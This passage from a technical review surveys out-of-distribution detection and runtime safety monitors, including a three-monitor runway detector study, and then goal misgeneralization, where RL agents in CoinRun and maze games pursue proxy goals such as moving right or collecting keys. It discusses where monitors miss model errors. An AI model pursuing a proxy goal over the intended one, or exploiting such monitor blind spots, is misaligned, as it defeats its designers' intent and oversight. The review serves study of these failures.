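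Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and FPR95 is 10%, then in a million inputs the detector correctly rejects 900 unfamiliar ones and wrongly rejects 49,950 familiar ones. Fewer than 2% of its rejections are correct, so an operator would soon be tempted to ignore them.

Test sets can also mislead. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the model's training data and the data the detector used to learn what was normal. After Balachandran removed memos from both, the AUROC rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only one, which is hard for other reasons, so this mistake doesn't seem widespread.

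### What the scores measure

All of these scores come from a classifier that learned only to separate known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no scoring formula can fix this. A logit-based score measures the classifier's uncertainty among the known labels, and a feature-based score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Detectors work because the scores often correlate with that probability, but the correlation isn't guaranteed.

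In the simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It was 95% accurate on the three known classes, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost entirely.

Li and colleagues also examined four models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each model they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the model's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, labeled as such. This gives the oracle a large advantage over any detector an engineer could deploy, which would have no such labels. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too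 strong, since a nonlinear classifier or one that used features from other layers might do better.

Real detectors also perform much worse than the oracle, largely because the Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction, and most directions are irrelevant to a given shift. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to pick out the most relevant directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new classes, made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. Engineers could choose the right directions only if they knew which shift to expect, and then they might be able to write it into an ODD.

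Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings, using a score that measures how a model responds when parts of it are switched off. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The model often contained the relevant information, but a detector could not locate it from familiar data alone.

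Scores based on logits also have problems, partly because they can mistake an ambiguous image for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, even though such photographs are ordinary for that dataset. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Logit-based scores can also miss unfamiliar images, since the models were as confident about pictures of striped textures as they were about familiar images. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of logit-based scores was over 60%.

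In a language test, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of examples from a different dataset for the same task, and more than 92% from a question-answering dataset. Accepting the examples from the same task may be harmless, because the model might well get them right. Some researchers therefore monitor for inputs that the particular model gets wrong, called out-of-model-scope inputs, instead of OOD inputs.

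### How well the remedies work

Supporters of detection have several replies, and outlier exposure has the most impressive results. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over six test sets was 51% with the softmax score, 8.5% with outlier exposure, and 3.3% with a version of outlier exposure that trains on the energy score.

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure and found that this improved detection on most datasets with new classes. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because they looked so unlike the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift. Outlier exposure teaches a model to be unsure about a wide range of unusual images, which can include a blurry cat it would otherwise have recognized.

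A related method gives the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method works when unfamiliar inputs resemble the extra class's examples, but engineers rarely know beforehand what those inputs will resemble.

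Larger pretrained models are a better answer, because a model that has learned to distinguish more things is more likely to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining generally helps. But even with the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best of six scores did worse than the oracle at every model size.

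Hybrid scores combine features and logits because each may help detect inputs that the other misses. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on new classes or nature photographs. The last layer computes the logits from the features, so two inputs with the same features also have the same logits.

Another approach trains several models, or estimates a range of plausible parameters for one model, and treats disagreement among their predictions as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But more training data makes plausible models agree more, even on inputs unlike any of that data. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

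A detector can instead model the training distribution directly and reject inputs with low probability density. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same variance. An exact model of the familiar data gives higher scores to numbers closer to 0 and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model centered far below 0 gives higher scores to lower numbers and gets 0.92. The exact model does worse because it gives low scores to numbers like −2, which is about 400 times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one. The right score also depends on where unfamiliar inputs tend to fall, so density alone is not enough.

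A more promising reply is to use earlier layers. Lee and colleagues found in 2018 that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than the last one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reported that intermediate layers contain useful information that the final layer often loses or compresses. Some of the supposedly irreducible error may therefore come from using the wrong layer, but changing layers doesn't solve the problem of choosing relevant directions without unfamiliar data.

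The high scores in the older papers are compatible with the poor scores in Li and colleagues' tests, because house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, whereas many of the hard cases involve new classes that resemble known ones. Detectors are useful for catching gross mismatches, but the evidence gives little reason to trust them with subtle ones.

### When detection is learnable at all

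Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then classify a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They prove that no number of examples guarantees success, even if no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar regions, and a detector that suits one arrangement fails in another.

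They also show that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all such arrangements, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is at most one percentage point better.

Detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions. One is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance apart. The learner can then draw a ball with that radius around every training example and accept only inputs inside a ball. No unfamiliar input can fall inside, and with more examples the balls cover more of the familiar region. Detection is also learnable if the two regions don't overlap and the probability density of either kind of input is suitably smooth, because then little of one kind can lie close to the other.

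These guarantees are generally non-uniform, meaning the learner eventually succeeds but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. Limiting the size of the familiar region makes the guarantees uniform, so the number of examples is fixed in advance, but it can still be enormous. With ten features and a cube-shaped familiar region whose sides are ten times τ, covering the region takes at least 4 billion balls.

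The theorems show only that a detector can succeed if a known gap exists in the space where it measures distance. In Li and colleagues' test, the cat and dog images clearly differ, but that difference was lost in the classifier's features.

### What narrow training removes

Training on a single kind of data can remove even very large differences between inputs from a classifier's learned representation. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) distinguish class features, such as signs of a disease, from domain features, such as those that identify an image as an X-ray. If every training image is an X-ray, this fact doesn't help to predict the disease. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on a single domain keeps no information about the domain if it compresses its inputs as far as the task allows. They write this as I(x_d; z) = 0, where x_d is the domain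 features, z is the learned representation and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.

Real training compresses less than this, so Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on 11 narrow datasets, including satellite images, leaf diseases and playing cards. For a classifier of colon tissue, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 53% on images from completely different domains, and even on handwritten digits it was 38%. The Mahalanobis score averaged a much better 12.5%, so the classifier had clearly kept some information about the domain and the collapse was only partial. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure mutual information directly.

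They also propose a remedy that uses two detectors in sequence. The first checks whether the input belongs to the right domain by measuring its distance to the nearest training images in the features of a general pretrained model. The second uses the specialized classifier's features to look for new classes within the domain. On the colon data, the first detector alone accepted practically no images from other domains, but it accepted 67% of images from tissue classes missing from the training data. Together, the two detectors accepted 0.2% of images from other domains and 41.5% of images from the missing classes.

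This method works well for gross mismatches but leaves the harder problem of detecting new classes largely unsolved. It can also fail if the training data contain outliers. A dataset of rocks included a marble countertop, and outliers like this raised the threshold so much that the detector accepted over half of the images from other domains.

A classifier's training task also affects which shifts a detector can find. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared fetal ultrasound classifiers trained on four tasks, including recognizing the scanner. The task affected how well detectors picked up both unusual image quality and unexpected anatomy, and the classifier a hospital would normally use was not always the best basis for detection.

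### What "out-of-distribution" means for a language model

Anyone can check that the colon classifier's training set contains no handwritten digits. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, and developers often don't disclose which part, so it is much harder to establish that a particular prompt is unlike anything in the training data. Some shifts are still easy to name, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a change of language, highly specialized jargon and words that have acquired a new meaning.

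Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this difficulty by training a small language model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos, so text with typos was out-of-distribution by construction. They examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into a small number of recognizable features. When every word contained a typo, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. They combined the features' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction error into a score for how unusual an input is for the model.

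They then introduced typos into MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in only 5% of words, the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active features in Llama rose. But the internet is full of typos, so misspelled questions can hardly be out-of-distribution for these models in the sense of being absent from training. "OOD" here means that an input produces unusual internal activity. Such activity may well be a useful warning sign, but treating it as OOD is the same substitution that Li and colleagues criticize in image classifiers.

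Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a definition of OOD inputs that accounts for the stages of training. A language model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of instructions and good responses, and then usually from human preferences between responses. If D⁽ᵏ⁾ is the data distribution at stage k, an input x is OOD for that stage when, for instance, its probability under D⁽ᵏ⁾ is below a threshold τ_k. The input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task.

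A coding request in a strange format, for example, may be familiar from the first stage but not from the instruction examples. If the model fails, it probably has the knowledge but doesn't follow the instruction, so giving it more facts wouldn't help. But no stage supplied the answer to a question about yesterday's news, so the system has to look it up. The definition helps diagnose failures but is hard to turn into a detector, since outsiders often can't sample the first stage's data. Wang and colleagues suggest looking instead for signs that the model is handling an input poorly, which assesses the model's competence rather than the input's source.

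Some researchers also use distance from the training data to explain why models succeed or fail. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) hypothesizes that step-by-step reasoning works to the extent that test questions resemble the training data, regardless of the model's architecture or size. Researchers can test this when they control the training data. If the data is undisclosed, the explanation can easily become circular, because the only evidence that a question was far from the training data may be that the model got it wrong.

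Zhao adds that a language model can face shifts in goals, hidden assumptions or the form of the interaction, as well as in its inputs. A prompt in ordinary words might require the model to apply an unfamiliar rule or use an unfamiliar tool, and a detector that scores only the wording could miss this. The deployment distribution also depends on the model. Users adapt their prompts to the model's answers, and automated evaluators influence the next round of training data. A threshold set on last year's conversations may therefore be wrong for this year's.

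## How the permitted domain, the training data and the model's competence overlap

An input can be outside the operational design domain (ODD), outside the training distribution, or one that the model gets wrong, and none of these implies the others. Engineers choose the ODD, the way they collect data determines the training distribution, and the errors depend on what the model learned. In the cases that researchers have measured, the three boundaries differ widely, so a rule about weather or a check for unfamiliar images can't be relied on to remove the errors.

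### Regions of the input space

Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD as a region C inside W, the set of everything a system could encounter. C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, and M contains gaps, labeled B, where the model still makes errors. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a self-driving car built for the European market.

- A Chinese traffic sign is outside C, because the car was never meant to drive in China.
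- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside C but outside M. The car may well meet it, but the model had too little data to learn it.
- Another European sign falls in B. The developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned this sign.

Each case needs a different remedy. A map can keep the car out of China, more photographs would help with the rare sign, and only different training would help with the sign in B.

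Hodge and colleagues describe both the rare sign and the sign in B as OOD with respect to the model. Strictly, the sign in B isn't OOD, because it came from the same source as the training images. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs should therefore accept it.

An input can also look familiar but be outside the ODD. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that may operate only in Munich. A standard OOD detector is unlikely to distinguish a street in Munich from one in another German city, but satellite positioning can. Cheng and colleagues want a detector to accept only inputs that are inside the ODD and for which the model is certain of its answer. They suggest testing this with a year of images recorded by cars that people already drive everywhere with driver assistance. Many of these images would come from outside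 the planned ODD, and engineers could count how many of those the detector accepts.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

S_f = { x : f(x) = y(x) }

where y(x) is the correct answer for x. Any other input is out-of-model-scope. This set belongs to one particular model, so retraining changes it even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real job is to catch out-of-model-scope inputs, and that OOD status is only a rough proxy for them.

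One difficulty is deciding where OOD begins. Guérin and colleagues took an image classifier with 93.7% accuracy and brightened its test images. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No brightness factor is an obvious threshold for calling the images OOD, but anyone with the labels can count the errors at each level.

Even with a clear boundary, accepting or rejecting inputs by OOD status would cause two kinds of error. A model often generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, so rejecting them throws away correct answers. It also makes mistakes on familiar inputs, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept. To measure this, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using labels that marked which images were familiar. They tested it on two networks and 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes,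 every rejection was correct, since the classifier had no right answer to give. But in at least half of these experiments, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. With altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common new classes are. Suppose a classifier is 93.7% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If half of all images show new classes, the detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches 14%, because most of the errors are on familiar images.

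The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the one that caught the largest share of errors was not clearly the best at catching OOD inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at detecting failures.

This argument is mainly about how to grade monitors, since the same scores can serve either purpose, but it also affects which images to fit them to. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the classifier gets wrong (127 out of 50,000 in one of these networks). When Guérin and colleagues left those images out, the share of errors that one monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at 68%. Grading by errors still requires unfamiliar data, because a test set of clear images can't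 show how a monitor will perform in fog. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including OOD images.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a separate monitor for each of the three boundaries and tested the monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. In their scheme, an ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, an OOD monitor examines only the input, and an out-of-model-scope monitor examines what the model does with the input. The softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores would all count as out-of-model-scope monitors because they depend on the model's response.

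The ODD is a landing cone taken from *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centerline, with further limits on its roll, pitch and yaw. The written ODD also requires clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The monitor checks only the cone, because the image data don't record the weather.

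The images came from *LARD* (2023), a public dataset whose makers had also started from a landing cone. Even so, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside the ODD. The training data lay entirely inside the ODD because Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. A developer who uses an existing dataset can't assume that its images all lie inside the ODD.

They then trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it hadn't seen. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else as one, or drew a box that didn't overlap closely enough with the true one, by a stricter standard than usual. The network made errors on 20.2% of the images.

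The monitors ran in series:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the cone.
2. The OOD monitor measured four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of them was extreme by the standard of the training images.
3. The out-of-model-scope monitor examined the network's last layer. During setup, it had recorded the ranges of values that accompanied correct detections, and it rejected a detection whose values fell outside them.

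Dario and colleagues report three measures that *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) had introduced in a more general form. In this experiment, each is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

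The table gives these measures in percent. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted. That share is 100% minus safety gain and availability cost.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
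| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

### How much the rejections helped

Together, the three monitors cut missed errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but they rejected 40.8% of all images to do so, and the network had got about three quarters of the rejected images right. Rejecting 40.8% of images at random would have cut missed errors to 12.0%.

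The error rate among accepted images therefore fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%. The out-of-model-scope monitor alone lowered it to about 18.1% while rejecting 10.6% of images. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two didn't lower the rate.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, from generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are accepted and lead to an error. Generalized risk is the same as residual hazard here. They recommend it for comparing methods across many thresholds, but selective risk is better for telling someone how far to trust an output that a particular system has just accepted. A pilot looking at a runway position on a screen needs the selective risk, and for that pilot the three monitors made little difference.

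Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The monitors do catch largely different errors, but three unrelated monitors with the same individual catch rates would have a combined safety gain of about 10.2%, slightly more than the actual 9.7%. The small overlap could be chance, so it doesn't show that each monitor catches a distinct kind of error.

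In the results for the ODD monitor, leaving the ODD indicated very little about whether the network would make an error. The network was wrong on 22% of the test images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, although it had trained only on images inside. The images outside made up 20.5% of the test set.

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained another runway detector only on runways inside a redrawn ODD, and it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways in a band just outside. The cone that defines the new ODD is narrower from side to side than the old one but allows a wider range of descent angles, so the same approach can be inside one version and outside the other. When they added runways from the band to the training data, the detector found over 95% of them, but its score inside the strict ODD fell. That score counts any runway found outside the ODD as a false alarm,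 so a model's scope depends partly on what its designers count as a correct answer.

### Corrupted images

The OOD monitor did much better when the images were degraded. Dario and colleagues added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. This didn't change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect, and they tested only the other two monitors. The network's error rate ranged from 24.2% in light fog to 81.6% with heavy noise.

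On average over the 15 settings, again calculated from the published figures, the network was wrong on 41% of images. The OOD monitor missed errors on 7% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor missed them on 34%. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on four out of five images, so it was sensible for the OOD monitor to reject every image. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught almost none of those errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that this monitor is more sensitive to such corruption because it relies on the network, which the corruption disrupts.

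The OOD monitor was good at detecting bad conditions but poor at picking out the errors within them. In five settings it rejected every image, including one with moderate blur where the network was right 58% of the time. In seven settings it accepted at least 15% of images. The error rate among those accepted images was lower than without a monitor in one setting and slightly higher in the other six. But the monitor accepted 81% of images with medium frosted blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass, and the network was wrong on 41% of them.

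Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. That rarity also means that most false alarms come from ordinary images, so an operator would have to decide whether protection against rare fog or a faulty camera justifies rejecting 15% of images on a clear day.

### Other models and better monitors

The runway experiment shows with a single network that the three boundaries can differ, since the network got some permitted images wrong and some forbidden ones right. It doesn't show how well monitors perform in general, because the test images were all synthetic, each monitor had a single threshold, and the OOD monitor used only four simple image properties. A detector based on a large pretrained model might do much better. The published figures also disagree slightly. Every test image contains one runway and the network found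 78.1% of them, which implies errors on at least 21.9% of images, not the published 20.2%. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

A more elaborate monitor for runway images scored much higher, but on an easier test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke a network's internal activity into 512 components, many of which respond to visible features such as runway edges and markings. Their monitor accepts an image if enough of the relevant components are active. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 with only 34 components.

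Valentin and colleagues also call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they define the term by whether the network has picked up the features it relies on. They tested whether the monitor could separate images that contained the runway from crops that left out all four of its corners, not whether it could detect the network's actual errors. This is useful for catching a camera pointed the wrong way. The network's typical error in locating the corners was 1.9 pixels, but the average was 4.4 because a minority of images had much larger errors. They didn't test whether the monitor would catch those images.

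*VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. An OOD detector trained with examples of the shifts separated shifted scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The robot failed in 27.5% of runs when the layout of objects had changed and in 77.5% when the camera had changed, so knowing that a scene had shifted, and even how, wasn't enough to tell whether a given run would fail. A separate failure predictor scored each run as it happened, and its AUROC rose from 0.69 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 60. When it scored only the runs that the OOD detector had flagged, 216 of the 1,400 shifted runs weren't scored, and 45 of those failed.

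All these tests score inputs or runs without considering what the system does after a rejection. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. The detector's monitor caught about three quarters of its errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of images. However, it prevented half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They also tested a drone that had to choose an emergency landing spot. A false alarm could be dangerous in that case, since rejecting a safe spot might leave the drone with only worse ones.

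## Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

The monitors for runway images check for individual wrong outputs. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, can fail even when each of its actions looks competent, because together they lead to the wrong outcome. Researchers have mostly studied this failure in simple video games, where they can train many agents, move one object and watch where each agent goes.

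### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that has learned to maximize a reward R and then encounters distribution shift. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably but now collects little of R because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes.

One explanation is that an agent with a goal produced the path. To calculate how well this fits, one lists the possible goals, gives each a weight, works out how likely the path would be for an agent pursuing each goal, and takes the weighted sum. This is the agent mixture. The other explanation is that a device produced the path, meaning a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. A weighted sum over possible rules gives the device mixture:

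p_agent(path) = Σ_R weight(R) × p(path | R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d weight(d) × p(path | d)

A policy, an agent's learned way of choosing actions, shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over its paths. For example, if a robot takes the shortest route to the same empty square from twenty different starting points, a single goal explains all twenty routes, which few simple rules could do.

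Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced its paths. For another policy, which moved at random until it happened on a memorized route, the probability was about 7%. The definition therefore classifies clear cases correctly, but it is much harder to apply to a trained network, because there is no obvious way to weight the possible goals and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

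The definition by Shah and colleagues covers any learning system. It requires that the training feedback was correct and that, in the new setting, the model's behavior fits a goal other than the intended one. The model must also still be capable of achieving the intended goal there, which they take to mean that a little tuning would get it to do so. This capability requirement makes the definition stricter than Langosco and colleagues'. Suppose an agent runs to the end of a level instead of getting a coin on a ledge that it never learned to reach. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally.

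Shah and colleagues produced a plainer capability failure by turning their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. If the designers of a coin-collecting game mistakenly reward the agent for reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that skips the coin and reaches the wall receives the full reward. If they reward it for collecting the coin, the same behavior receives no reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that scoring the bad behavior with the training reward is therefore a practical way to tell the two problems apart. A high score suggests that the reward was wrong, and a low score suggests that the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

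### When a proxy goal can win

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences that fail as soon as anything changes. Second, a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it under the shift. Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

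Even under these conditions, the agent might learn the intended goal, but its inductive biases often favor a proxy that is simpler or denser. "Move right" is simpler than "get the coin" because the agent doesn't have to recognize a coin. A proxy is denser if the agent makes progress on it more often, so the agent gets feedback more often. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience often collected more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy, so learning a proxy can be a good solution during training.

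An agent's own learning can cause the shift. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees couldn't grow back after the last one fell, the agent never recovered.

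### Coins, keys and colored lines

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

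A maze experiment gave a similar result. The agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved the cheese, it went to the corner anyway. They also trained the agent with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agent did when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

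In the keys-and-chests game, each chest takes one key and only opening chests gives reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, and an agent that concentrated on keys did very well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in the corner of the screen.

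Another maze experiment separated color from shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines, because the training data are consistent with either color or shape as the goal.

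The explanation that the agent learned "yellow" and not "line" is only roughly right. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They first fixed a flaw in the original images: shrinking them to the size the agent received had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. With new images, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

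But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a green line instead of a red one, many of the agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow combines red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the red grid will respond to a yellow gem but not to a green line. One that relied on the green grid can detect both, and the researchers think these are the agents that chose the line. In a version with black backgrounds, they used each agent's choice between a red and a green line as a sign of which grid it relied on. This explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem to the red line.

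Nothing in training favored one grid over the other, and the same procedure with a different seed could produce the opposite preference. Some outcomes were also very rare. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who tested one agent, or even a hundred, could easily miss such a case.

### Whether "goal" describes more than a habit

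The CoinRun agent could be described as having no goal, only a habit of running right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin is often on the way, so even an agent that ignores coins can collect many of them. For comparison, an untrained script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected 55.50% of the coins.

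The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance over so many levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

However, the script is a poor control because it lacks the agent's skills as well as any tendency to seek coins. Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their own replication of CoinRun by making the coin invisible, and their trained agent collected nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it. Some agents may therefore be weakly attracted to the coin, but it wasn't the agent's main target in either study.

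These tests show only what the agents weren't pursuing, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to find out what they were pursuing. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as the goal, but it does little to answer the skeptic. An agent that runs past the place where it received every reward in training seems to be acting out of habit more than trying to bring about an outcome.

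The same agent also contained a second proxy. Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was right in front of the wall, and those estimates barely changed when a coin was visible. The actor ran through the spot where the critic's estimates were highest, so no single goal describes both the actor and the critic.

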